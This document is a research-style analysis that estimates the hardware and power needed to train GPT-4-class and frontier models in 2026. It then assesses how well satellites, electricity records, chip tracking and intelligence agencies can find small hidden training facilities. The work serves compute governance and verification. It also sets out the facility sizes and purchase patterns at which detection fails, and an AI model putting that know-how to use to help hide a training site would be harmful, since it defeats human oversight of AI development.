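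From the A100 to Rubin, the number of chips falls 40- to 50-fold and the power 10- to 15-fold. The Rubin row is the least reliable because it relies on Nvidia's projection for a much larger model. If Rubin were only 3.5 times as fast as the GB200, which is the ratio of their peak speeds, the run would need about 700 chips and up to 2.7 MW. With hardware improvements alone, the site still needs a couple of megawatts.

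### A small model that OpenAI has already trained

In August 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models with public parameters, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training run of the larger one at 2.1 million H100-hours and says the smaller one needed almost ten times fewer. "Almost" suggests slightly more than 0.21 million, so a range up to 0.25 million seems fair. Ninety days is 2,160 hours, which gives

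**0.21–0.25 million chip-hours / 2,160 hours ≈ 97–116 H100s**

That is 13 to 15 servers, drawing 0.16–0.19 MW with cooling. The calculation needs no guess about utilisation, since OpenAI gave the chip-hours directly.

The compute in FLOP is less certain. Epoch AI estimates 4.9×10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120b, and a tenth of that would be about 5×10^23 for gpt-oss-20b. If the H100s ran only as fast as DeepSeek's H800s, gpt-oss-20b took about 2.6×10^23 FLOP. These two estimates are 40 to 80 times lower than the compute used in the reference run.

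The table compares gpt-oss-20b with GPT-4o, a slightly harder standard than GPT-4. The first GPT-4o scores 128.8 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and the original GPT-4 scores 125.8. DeepSeek published the table's GPT-4o scores alongside V3's, and the test conditions differ somewhat. The gpt-oss models can reason at low, medium or high effort.

| Test | gpt-oss-20b, low | gpt-oss-20b, high | gpt-oss-120b, high | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
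|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 80.4 | 85.3 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 56.8 | 71.5 | 80.1 | 49.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 37.4 | 60.7 | 62.4 | 38.8 |

At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b is far ahead of GPT-4 in science and coding but falls just short of it on MMLU, where OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 at release. It is weaker outside English, averaging 75.7% on a human-translated version of MMLU in 14 languages and scoring 50.1% in Yoruba. On the hardest part of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, it scores 10.8%, against 30.0% for the larger gpt-oss-120b.

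OpenAI attributes gpt-oss-20b's weaker results on knowledge-heavy tests to its small size. The finished model is a 12.8 GiB file, which can't hold everything that GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters could, however it is trained. Tools make up for some of this. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, gpt-oss-20b scores 10.9% alone and 17.3% with tools such as web search. The model also handles only text, whereas GPT-4 could read images.

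Part of the strength in reasoning comes from using more compute when the model is used. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b writes over 20,000 tokens per AIME mathematics competition problem on average. But 20,000 tokens would cost a user less than a cent at the median price of $0.35 per million output tokens that Artificial Analysis (2025) found in August 2025.

gpt-oss-20b also benefited from OpenAI's work on larger models. OpenAI trained it to reason with techniques similar to those behind o3, and *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the process as similar to o4-mini's. OpenAI doesn't say whether the training data included text from those models. A reader commenting on Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggested that OpenAI could have distilled gpt-oss-20b from another model. If so, a developer with a hundred H100s would also need access to a strong model. That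 access is easier to get in late 2026 than when OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, because several stronger models now have public parameters.

The figure of 0.21 million chip-hours may also exclude reinforcement learning, since the model card lists it under pre-training. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 took about 5% of V3's chip-hours, so the omission would matter little if OpenAI's proportions were similar, but OpenAI may have done much more reinforcement learning.

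Other small models support the same conclusion with less help from long reasoning. These are scores on Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March version | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4, June version | June 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 121.7 |
| Phi-3-medium | April 2024 | 4.0×10^23 | 120.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0×10^24 | 125.4 |
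| Llama 3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1.2×10^24 | 115.1 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 9.3×10^23 | 131.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3×10^24 | 133.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9×10^24 | 140.6 |

Microsoft's Phi-4 beat the original GPT-4 with 23 times less compute. At the speed of DeepSeek-V3's chips, about 350 H800s drawing 0.6 MW would have trained it in 90 days. Meta used more compute than that on Llama 3.1-8B, which scores 16 points lower, so this little compute is enough only with the right data. Microsoft relied heavily on text generated by other models, so Phi-4's training again depended partly on a larger model.

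The index is too imprecise to settle close cases. The two versions of GPT-4 came from the same training run but score four points apart, so Phi-3-medium, trained with less than half of Phi-4's compute, arguably matches one of them and is clearly behind the other.

### Projecting the fall in compute to 2026

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, more than half a year before its release, so its recipe dates from then. About 4.4 years passed between mid-2022 and December 2026. If the compute needed falls by a factor *g* each year, a GPT-4-class model now takes

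**2×10^25 / g^4.4**

With *g* at 3, training would take about 1.6×10^23 FLOP, which is 90 days on 60 H100s at V3's speed or on about 20 GB200s. With *g* at 10, it would take about 8×10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could finish in 27 days.

Training a GPT-4-class model on a single chip in a month would be extraordinary, and existing models provide no evidence of it. The table compares both projections with the compute developers actually used.

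| Date | Falling 3× a year | Falling 10× a year | Model from that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.4×10^24 | 7×10^22 | Phi-4: 9.3×10^23 |
| August 2025 | 6.6×10^23 | 1.6×10^22 | gpt-oss-20b: 2.6–5×10^23 |
| December 2026 | 1.6×10^23 | 8×10^20 | |

Phi-4 used 13 times as much training compute as it would have if the compute needed had fallen tenfold a year, and gpt-oss-20b used 16 to 30 times as much. Both used somewhat less than a threefold annual fall would predict. Measured from mid-2022, the two models imply that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 3.3 to 4.1 a year.

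The starting date explains part of the discrepancy. The fits that gave roughly tenfold progress a year at GPT-4's level start at its release in March 2023. Moving the start back to mid-2022 adds eight months of unmeasured progress at that rate, a factor of about five. The fits also end in 2025 and include the one-off gain from reasoning models. Even EXAONE 4.0, the tiny model at the end of Scher's line for GPT-4's level, is about eight times above the tenfold projection.

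Some savings, such as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, also shrink as the run gets smaller. If we measure a saving among runs of 10^24 FLOP and apply it repeatedly until the run reaches 10^21 FLOP, we assume that it stays constant over three orders of magnitude.

At six FLOP per parameter per token, 8×10^20 FLOP would train a 3-billion-parameter model on about 45 billion tokens, roughly 1/330 of the text DeepSeek used for V3. Most of the facts GPT-4 can reproduce would be missing from the training data or appear too rarely for the model to learn. Heavy distillation could perhaps give such a model GPT-4's score on one narrow test, but the model could not plausibly match GPT-4 across the full range of tasks.

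Prices also give indirect evidence for the lower rate. Scher cites an analysis by Gundlach and colleagues of what it costs to run models of a given ability. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they estimate that better algorithms yield a gain of around threefold a year. Scher treats this as a small reason to doubt rates of 20- to 60-fold a year, since the costs of running and training a model can fall at different speeds.

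### DeepSeek-V3 on a single rack

V3 makes a good test of the newest hardware, because the model fits easily in the memory of one 72-chip Vera Rubin rack. Nvidia lists the rack's peak training speed as 1.26×10^18 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and 2.52×10^18 in 4-bit. At 20% of the 4-bit peak, V3's pre-training would take

**3.3×10^24 / (0.2 × 2.52×10^18) ≈ 6.5 million seconds ≈ 76 days**

This is optimistic. A fifth of the 4-bit peak equals two fifths of the 8-bit peak, more than twice what DeepSeek's H800s managed.

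Another method avoids peak speeds and multiplies the GB200's 3.2-fold benchmark gain over Hopper, which Nvidia measured, by the fourfold gain projected for Rubin. Starting from V3's 2.664 million H800-hours, the rack would need

**2.664×10^6 / (72 × 3.2 × 4) ≈ 2,890 hours ≈ 120 days**

| Assumption | Days on one rack |
|---|---|
| 20% of the 4-bit peak | 76 |
| 33% of the 8-bit peak, as Nvidia measured on the GB300 | 92 |
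| GB200 benchmark gain times Nvidia's Rubin projection | 120 |
| 20% of the 8-bit peak | 152 |
| 17% of the 8-bit peak, as DeepSeek achieved on the H800 | 178 |

The longest time is probably too pessimistic, because DeepSeek lost much of its speed to slow links between servers, and a single Rubin rack has no such links. The shortest time assumes that 4-bit training gives nearly its full speedup on a mixture-of-experts model, where faster matrix multiplication has helped least. Three to five months seems a fair estimate. The rack would draw 0.23–0.28 MW with cooling and take up about 50 square metres with its pumps and transformers. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need between one and two racks.

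All of this depends on hardware that Nvidia describes as in full production but that small buyers may struggle to get. For the GB300, Nvidia has measured speeds. At 1.65×10^15 FLOP/s per chip, V3's pre-training would need about 260 chips for 90 days, or about 340 after allowing for the usual gap between a benchmark and a real run. Those 260 to 340 chips would fill four or five racks and draw 0.6–0.8 MW. A single GB300 rack could do the same pre-training in 11 to 14 months.

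### An earlier estimate for GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 3.14×10^23 FLOP on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips in 14.8 days. According to an informal estimate from around the end of 2023, matching GPT-3 by then took 170 times less compute and 414 times less hardware. By that estimate, 1,264 H100s, which have the same combined peak speed as the 10,000 V100s, would reach GPT-3's level in under an hour.

The figure of 414 is already adjusted for chip speed, so it excludes the gain from replacing V100s with H100s. The difference between 170 and 414 comes entirely from utilisation higher than the 19.6% in GPT-3's run. With the faster chips included, chip-hours would fall about 3,300-fold.

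At 25,000 A100s for 90 days, GPT-4's training run took 54 million chip-hours, or about 17 million H100-hours when converted by peak speed. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b in 0.21–0.25 million H100-hours, a drop of 68- to 80-fold in about three years, or roughly fourfold a year. The GPT-3 estimate gives a similar rate of 4.3-fold a year.

That agreement is closer than the evidence justifies. The GPT-3 estimate multiplies six gains, but OpenAI had probably already used two of them for GPT-4, the Chinchilla correction (a factor of about 3) and the mixture-of-experts design (about 2.5). Without them, 414 falls to about 55. Multiplying separately measured gains also tends to overstate the total. The estimate is uncertain too, with a 27% chance that the true figure is above 1,000.

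On the other hand, it deliberately leaves out training text written by GPT-4, and it predates reasoning models. Those seem to be the gains that helped gpt-oss-20b most. Also, nobody had run the recipe for GPT-3, whereas gpt-oss-20b has been trained.

### Chips, megawatts and square metres

| What the developer trains in 90 days | Chips | Facility power (MW) | Building (m²) | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
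| GPT-4's recipe | 2,450 GB200s | 4.9 | 980 | outside estimate of compute, measured chip speed |
| V3's recipe | 260–340 GB300s | 0.6–0.8 | 120–160 | published run, measured chip speed |
| V3's recipe | 74–142 Rubin chips | 0.24–0.55 | 50–110 | published run, projected chip speed |
| A model like gpt-oss-20b | 97–116 H100s | 0.16–0.19 | 30–40 | developer's own chip-hours |
| A model like gpt-oss-20b | 30–36 GB200s | 0.06–0.07 | 12–14 | same, with benchmark speed-up |
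| Threefold yearly fall since 2022 | 20 GB200s | 0.04 | 8 | extrapolation |

For a model that matches GPT-4 broadly, including its factual knowledge, a reasonable estimate is 0.25 to 0.8 MW and 50 to 160 square metres, with 0.5 MW as a single guess. For a model that only has to match GPT-4 on reasoning and coding tests, 0.05 to 0.2 MW seems to be enough, or about 30 to 120 chips depending on their generation. A year-long run would need only a quarter of the chips and power in each row, though V3 would still need about 28 Rubin chips to fit in memory.

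Very little of the uncertainty comes from the chips, since the methods for estimating the speed of Blackwell and Rubin disagree by a factor of about two. Choosing between V3 and gpt-oss-20b as the stand-in for GPT-4 changes the compute by a factor of 7 to 13, and that choice depends on which abilities count. The yearly rate matters most, because threefold and tenfold rates differ by a factor of 200 over 4.4 years.

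More data of the same kind may not narrow that gap much. Scher's line for GPT-4's level falls 8.6-fold a year. When Scher kept only the models whose compute Epoch AI marks as "confident", which excludes GPT-4, the rate rose to 40-fold. Leaving out one model at a time gave rates between 8- and 33-fold. A developer deciding how many chips to buy would do better to start from a completed run, of which V3 and gpt-oss-20b are the best documented.

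## At what size does a training facility become hard to find?

A training run that matches GPT-4 now takes roughly 0.05 to 0.8 MW and at most about 160 square metres. Researchers find large AI sites by their cooling equipment, power supply, land area and paperwork, and a smaller site has less of each.

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how these traces weaken across four facility sizes, from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 100. Using their figure of 1,000 watts per chip, these sizes correspond to 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 MW. The table gives their ratings of three ways to spot the facility itself, assuming the operator isn't trying to hide it.

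| H100-equivalents | Power (MW) | Satellite images | Aerial images | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | work | work | work |
| 10,000 | 10 | work | work | work partly |
| 1,000 | 1 | fail | work partly | work partly |
| 100 | 0.1 | fail | fail | fail |

They expect that if the operator tries to hide the site, all three methods will work only partly at 100 MW and fail at 10 MW and below. They say they studied this case only lightly and that the uncertainty is large.

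### Cooling equipment

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and much of the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors. At 10 MW, that equipment is typically an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant, which makes economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. The towers stand on the ground in tall rows, unlike the small units on some commercial roofs. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 10 MW site can fit in about 2,000 square metres, so a tower array next to it looks out of place.

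At 1 MW, manufacturers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers, the same long boxes that sit on roofs or concrete pads at hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices. At 0.1 MW, a container-sized facility needs only the kind of packaged air-conditioning unit that 43% of US commercial buildings have.

Building statistics alone don't distinguish the 10 MW site from the 1 MW site. Only 3% of US commercial buildings have central chillers, and only 3% of the smaller buildings have cooling towers. The 10 MW site stands out because its cooling plant is so large for its building.

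The size of the cooling plant depends on power, so the limits are more reliable when stated in megawatts than in H100-equivalents. A 10 MW site using Vera Rubin racks would have the 8-bit performance of 23,000 to 27,000 H100s.

### The evidence for the 10 MW limit

The limit rests mainly on work by Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 published a program that judges from satellite images whether a site is a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample. It missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

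Four misses are weak evidence. A program that could recognise half of all such sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also has no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so recognition could start to fail anywhere in that range.

For a search, false alarms matter as much as misses, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't report a false-alarm rate. If the program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false alarms, and somebody would have to check each one.

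Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this single analysis. They think the analysis is enough to show that a facility of that size can be detected, but they don't treat that size as the smallest detectable.

### Recognising a site and finding one

Clymer's program evaluates images that someone has already chosen. Finding an unknown site in a whole country is harder, and public researchers rarely do it from images alone. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its catalogue of AI data centres, the search usually starts with company announcements, news reports, social media posts or other databases.

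After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's staff looked through images of Madison County. They found a large area of freshly cleared land, with buildings that matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. To tell a data centre from a warehouse or factory, they look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Permits often provide the address and the generators' capacity.

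These features are not always visible, even at big sites. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling equipment outside, though it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks draw more power.

The catalogue lists 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power, an average of nearly 160 MW each. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the catalogue covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity (90% interval 30% to 79%). A year earlier, it covered about 15% of the capacity chipmakers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Public searching has clearly improved, although some of the increase in coverage presumably comes from new giant sites, which are the easiest to find.

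The missing half isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also acknowledges a gap in its coverage of sites under 100 MW, which could together account for a significant amount of computing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more pessimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who contributed to Epoch AI's catalogue, thinks it may not be feasible to find even sites of 50 to 100 MW or more without knowing where they are, because the buildings can look too generic. Smaller data centres often occupy existing buildings. The author calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present", since it would need a great many training images and an accurate way to distinguish data centres from other industrial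 sites.

Satellite images are better for tracking construction at a known site than for finding an unknown one. At the site of a planned 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, an image from May 2024 shows two fenced yards and some storage units. Nothing in the image suggested a data centre, and the company did not announce the project until five months later.

These assessments are compatible. At about 10 MW, someone looking at the right building can probably tell what it is. But even at 100 MW, there is little public evidence that anyone can find an unknown site from images alone.

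### Electricity records

A data centre uses a lot of electricity day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. With a utility's cooperation, investigators can look for customers with a large, flat load. The search is harder when many other customers fit that description, and Koopmanschap and Barten give how many there are at each size.

| Continuous load | Data centres worldwide above this size | Other customers with similar loads |
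|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 335–1,325 | cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and universities |
| 1 MW | somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses, supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration |
| 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | mid-sized commercial customers, of which the US has millions |

The data-centre counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who were 70% confident that the number was between 335 and 1,325. Koopmanschap and Barten say this is probably an undercount because it misses some company-owned and Chinese facilities. The study also predates most of the current building boom. Cryptocurrency mines add many candidates. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 MW.

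The last row overstates the problem at 0.1 MW. The United States may have millions of mid-sized commercial customers, but far fewer can draw that much power around the clock. A million customers doing so would use about 880 TWh a year, well over half of what the US commercial sector buys. The actual number of these customers is probably still too large for anyone to inspect every site.

Combining detection methods reduces false alarms but misses more real sites. Suppose that satellite images wrongly flag one ordinary building in a hundred, and electricity records do the same. If the errors are independent, both methods flag only one ordinary building in ten thousand, so a search of a million buildings produces a hundred false alarms instead of ten thousand. But if each method catches half of the real sites, both will flag only a quarter of them.

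Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two methods as independent. That seems right for false alarms, since a hospital with a large chiller plant needn't have a flat electricity load. It seems less true for misses, because smaller facilities have less cooling equipment and use less electricity, so both methods are likely to miss a small one.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Investigators can also trace chips from the factories to their buyers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend this over searching for secret data centres. They expect that a state that already has the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000, and that developers could link many such clusters for one training run. Five thousand H100s draw 5 to 8 MW, just under the size at which satellite detection is known to work.

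Using public records, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million H100-equivalents to named owners. Koopmanschap and Barten use these numbers and describe them as chips, but they must be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Google's capacity equals about 5 million H100s and is around 25% of the world total, which matches a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies hold 71% of the total.

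That leaves about 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of them to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners. Its *FAQ* says the most important of these other owners are probably smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, followed by government-backed national projects, companies that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories. So most of the 4.5 million are probably in ordinary data centres whose owners analysts haven't listed individually.

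Koopmanschap and Barten guess that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for after more tracing, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A single cluster of that size, at 1,000 watts per chip, would draw 1 GW, about as much as the largest known site, so it could hardly go unnoticed. But the same chips could fill a hundred sites of 10 MW or ten thousand of 0.1 MW. The count limits the total computing power that is unaccounted for, but it doesn't show where that computing power is.

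### Smuggled chips

The best-studied missing chips are those that reached China in breach of US export rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first adds up alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, taken from indictments and investigative journalism, and scales up the total to account for undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each handles, which gives 700,000. Earlier analysts had estimated 452,000, well within the same range.

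The alleged cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up about 90% of that. One is an indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The other concerns the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, though Nvidia found about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. Few of the allegations had been proved in court when Epoch AI published its estimate, and the missing 50,000 GPUs may not have gone to China.

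The largest uncertainty is how many cases of chip diversion go undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of the diverted chips, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80%. It has no direct measurement of this share and relies partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

Epoch AI assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from sales to the largest buyers. According to the *Methodology* for its ownership data, most seem to have passed through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies. The smuggled chips are probably among the 3.36 million chips with other owners, and 660,000 would be about a fifth of that group.

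Illegal chip transfers can still leave records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Investigators can use a gap like this to decide which route to examine, but it doesn't identify the chips or the buildings they went to.

Small purchases are harder to see. One seller told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. If those were H100s, one order would be more than enough to train a model like gpt-oss-20b in 90 days, which takes about 100 of them.

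### Why chip counting depends less on facility size

A chip passes through the same few companies whether it ends up in a cluster of 100 or 100,000. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

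Recording every chip as it leaves the factory works the same way at any facility size, so they expect the search for hidden buildings to fail before the tracking of new chips does.

Tracking has to be more accurate when the facility of concern is smaller. If records missed 1% of 20 million H100-equivalents, 200,000 would be untracked, enough for 20 sites of 10,000 or 2,000 sites of 100. Chips sold before tracking began also have to be located by other means.

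### What intelligence agencies could add

Public researchers use public documents and commercial satellite images, which cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each when recent and sharp. Intelligence agencies have their own satellites, human sources and intercepted communications, and governments can obtain customs, bank and utility records. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that agencies may do better than open research suggests, but say that public information is too limited to tell how much better.

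Thermal images are promising because they record heat, which ordinary photographs don't. The Federation of American Scientists suggests them as the next step for public research. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched a satellite that takes thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, probably fine enough to show warm roofs and chillers. Such an image might distinguish a 1 MW cluster from an office building that cools down at night. It would be less useful for distinguishing the cluster from a hospital or cold store, which also gives off heat all night.

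Other sensors can pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions from cooling and computing equipment, including equipment underground. They only work near the target, so they are suited to confirming a suspected site but not to searching a whole country. Intercepting internet traffic probably helps little, because a training cluster exchanges nearly all its data internally.

Purchase records may be the agencies' biggest advantage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' documents could reveal undeclared sites, which inspectors could then visit. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers financial and procurement intelligence well suited to this work and compares it to banks' monitoring for suspicious payment patterns. It judges, without testing the claim,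 that no single tool would defeat a determined state but that the tools together would restore the ability to find hidden projects.

Agencies probably gain most between 1 and 10 MW, where a site still has a chiller plant and a noticeable electricity bill, and a second source could establish what these indicate. At 0.1 MW, the outside of the building gives almost no clues, and there are few potential informants because only a handful of people work there. The most likely lead is a record of who bought the chips.

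Such leads can arrive late. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat smuggler can expose earlier shipments, which makes detection easier than interception. But in the Supermicro case, the public indictment came long after the US government put a hold on shipments to the suspected buyer. A 90-day training run could finish before investigators knew where to look.

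## When would capabilities of concern fit in a facility that is hard to find?

A developer can now train a GPT-4-class model in a facility that draws less than 1 MW, which is too small to find by satellite and hard to identify from electricity records. The abilities that worry governments today appeared in 2026, in models trained at much larger sites. How long those abilities will require a large site depends on how much compute they take now and how fast that amount falls.

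### Which capabilities, and which models have them

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It passes CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

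Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed CB-1, though it says it cannot be fully confident. The model scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions that include images, where human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic judges that the model falls short of CB-2. Biology experts who worked with it rated its usefulness at a median of 2 out of 4. Testers also found that it rarely had new ideas and sometimes made errors of scale that only a skilled user would catch.

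A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a high-level goal. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the company's first model to reach this level. OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

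Astra did much better than Sol on tests of hacking ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On a version that uses only flaws from the previous three months, which the models are less likely to have met in training, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also ran both models, with their safeguards off, against a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra broke in on every completed run and Sol on none.

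A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has not crossed it, because the company sees no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI, and because the model is not close to replacing Anthropic's senior researchers.

Barnett's broader definition of a dangerous model includes models that could help build a dangerous successor and models that someone could modify into a dangerous one. By that standard, a model can count as dangerous well before it passes any developer's test. DeepSeek needed only 5% of V3's chip-hours to turn it into a strong reasoning model.

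### How much compute they took

Outsiders know little about how these models were trained. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture or training methods of Mythos 5, the predecessor of 5.1. OpenAI has disclosed slightly more about Astra. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying that Astra's training was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. The article also mentions 100,000 server racks, but that many would draw about 12 GW, so Huang must have meant chips.

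A cluster of 100,000 GB200s would draw about 200 MW with cooling. If all of them ran for 90 days (a guess) at the speed Nvidia measured on DeepSeek-V3, they would perform about 8×10^26 FLOP, or 40 times the reference run. That is probably more compute than the Critical threshold requires, since OpenAI was trying to build the best model it could rather than pass a cyber test with as little compute as possible.

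A training run of 10^26 FLOP is a middle case. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than that, and Epoch's trend implies about 30 such models by the start of 2027. On GB300s, a 90-day run of that size would take 7,800 to 10,000 chips and about 20 MW.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The best-documented model near the frontier is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, which DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, pre-training took

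**6 × 49×10^9 × 33×10^12 ≈ 9.7×10^24 FLOP**

which is half the reference run and three times what DeepSeek-V3 needed. At the speed V3's chips achieved, 3,700 H800s drawing about 6 MW would finish in 90 days. On GB300s, with the usual allowance for the gap between benchmarks and real runs, the job takes 760 to 990 chips and about 2 MW.

DeepSeek estimates from reasoning tests that the model is three to six months behind the best ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it in April on a wider set of benchmarks and found a lag of about eight months, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. OpenAI released GPT-5 eight months before that test, in August 2025. So a 2 MW site can now train a model roughly as good as the best models of the second half of 2025. These results don't establish whether V4-Pro would pass CB-1, because a lag on general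 benchmarks is a weak guide to a specific ability.

The calculation leaves out a good deal of work:

- **Attention.** For V3, the rule of six missed about an eighth of the FLOP. V4 uses a different form of attention, so the missing share could be larger or smaller.
- **Instability.** The loss spiked during training, and DeepSeek had to roll back. Its remedy made training about 20% slower while it was switched on, although DeepSeek used it only for a while after each spike.
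- **Post-training.** DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, each with example answers and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate all of them.
- **The smaller sibling.** DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, took another 2.5×10^24 FLOP.
- **Experiments and data.** Cottier and colleagues' range of 1.2 to 4 times the final run would put the total between 1.2×10^25 and 3.9×10^25 FLOP.

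Of the compute left out of this estimate, post-training is the part most likely to grow. Epoch AI found that reasoning post-training had scaled much faster than pre-training, so the 5% figure for R1 is no longer a reliable guide. If post-training and tests took as much compute as pre-training, a 2 MW site would need 180 days instead of 90.

### A cheaper model five months later

In September 2026 DeepSeek released a model that needed less than half as much pre-training compute. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes 16 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens of text and images, which comes to 4.3×10^24 FLOP. The model uses only 8 billion parameters per token when it reads a prompt, but training runs every token through the whole network. DeepSeek tested the pre-trained versions of its models, before any post-training, under identical conditions:

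| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute (FLOP) | 2.5×10^24 | 9.7×10^24 | 4.3×10^24 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 57.4 | 64.5 | 61.1 |
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 30.1 | 55.2 | 42.3 |

V4.1-Flash also predicted private text, such as DeepSeek's own code and documents, better than V4-Pro did. Nobody outside DeepSeek could have tuned a model to that text, though DeepSeek chose the text. Training V4.1-Flash on GB300s would take 340 to 440 chips for 90 days and 0.8 to 1.0 MW.

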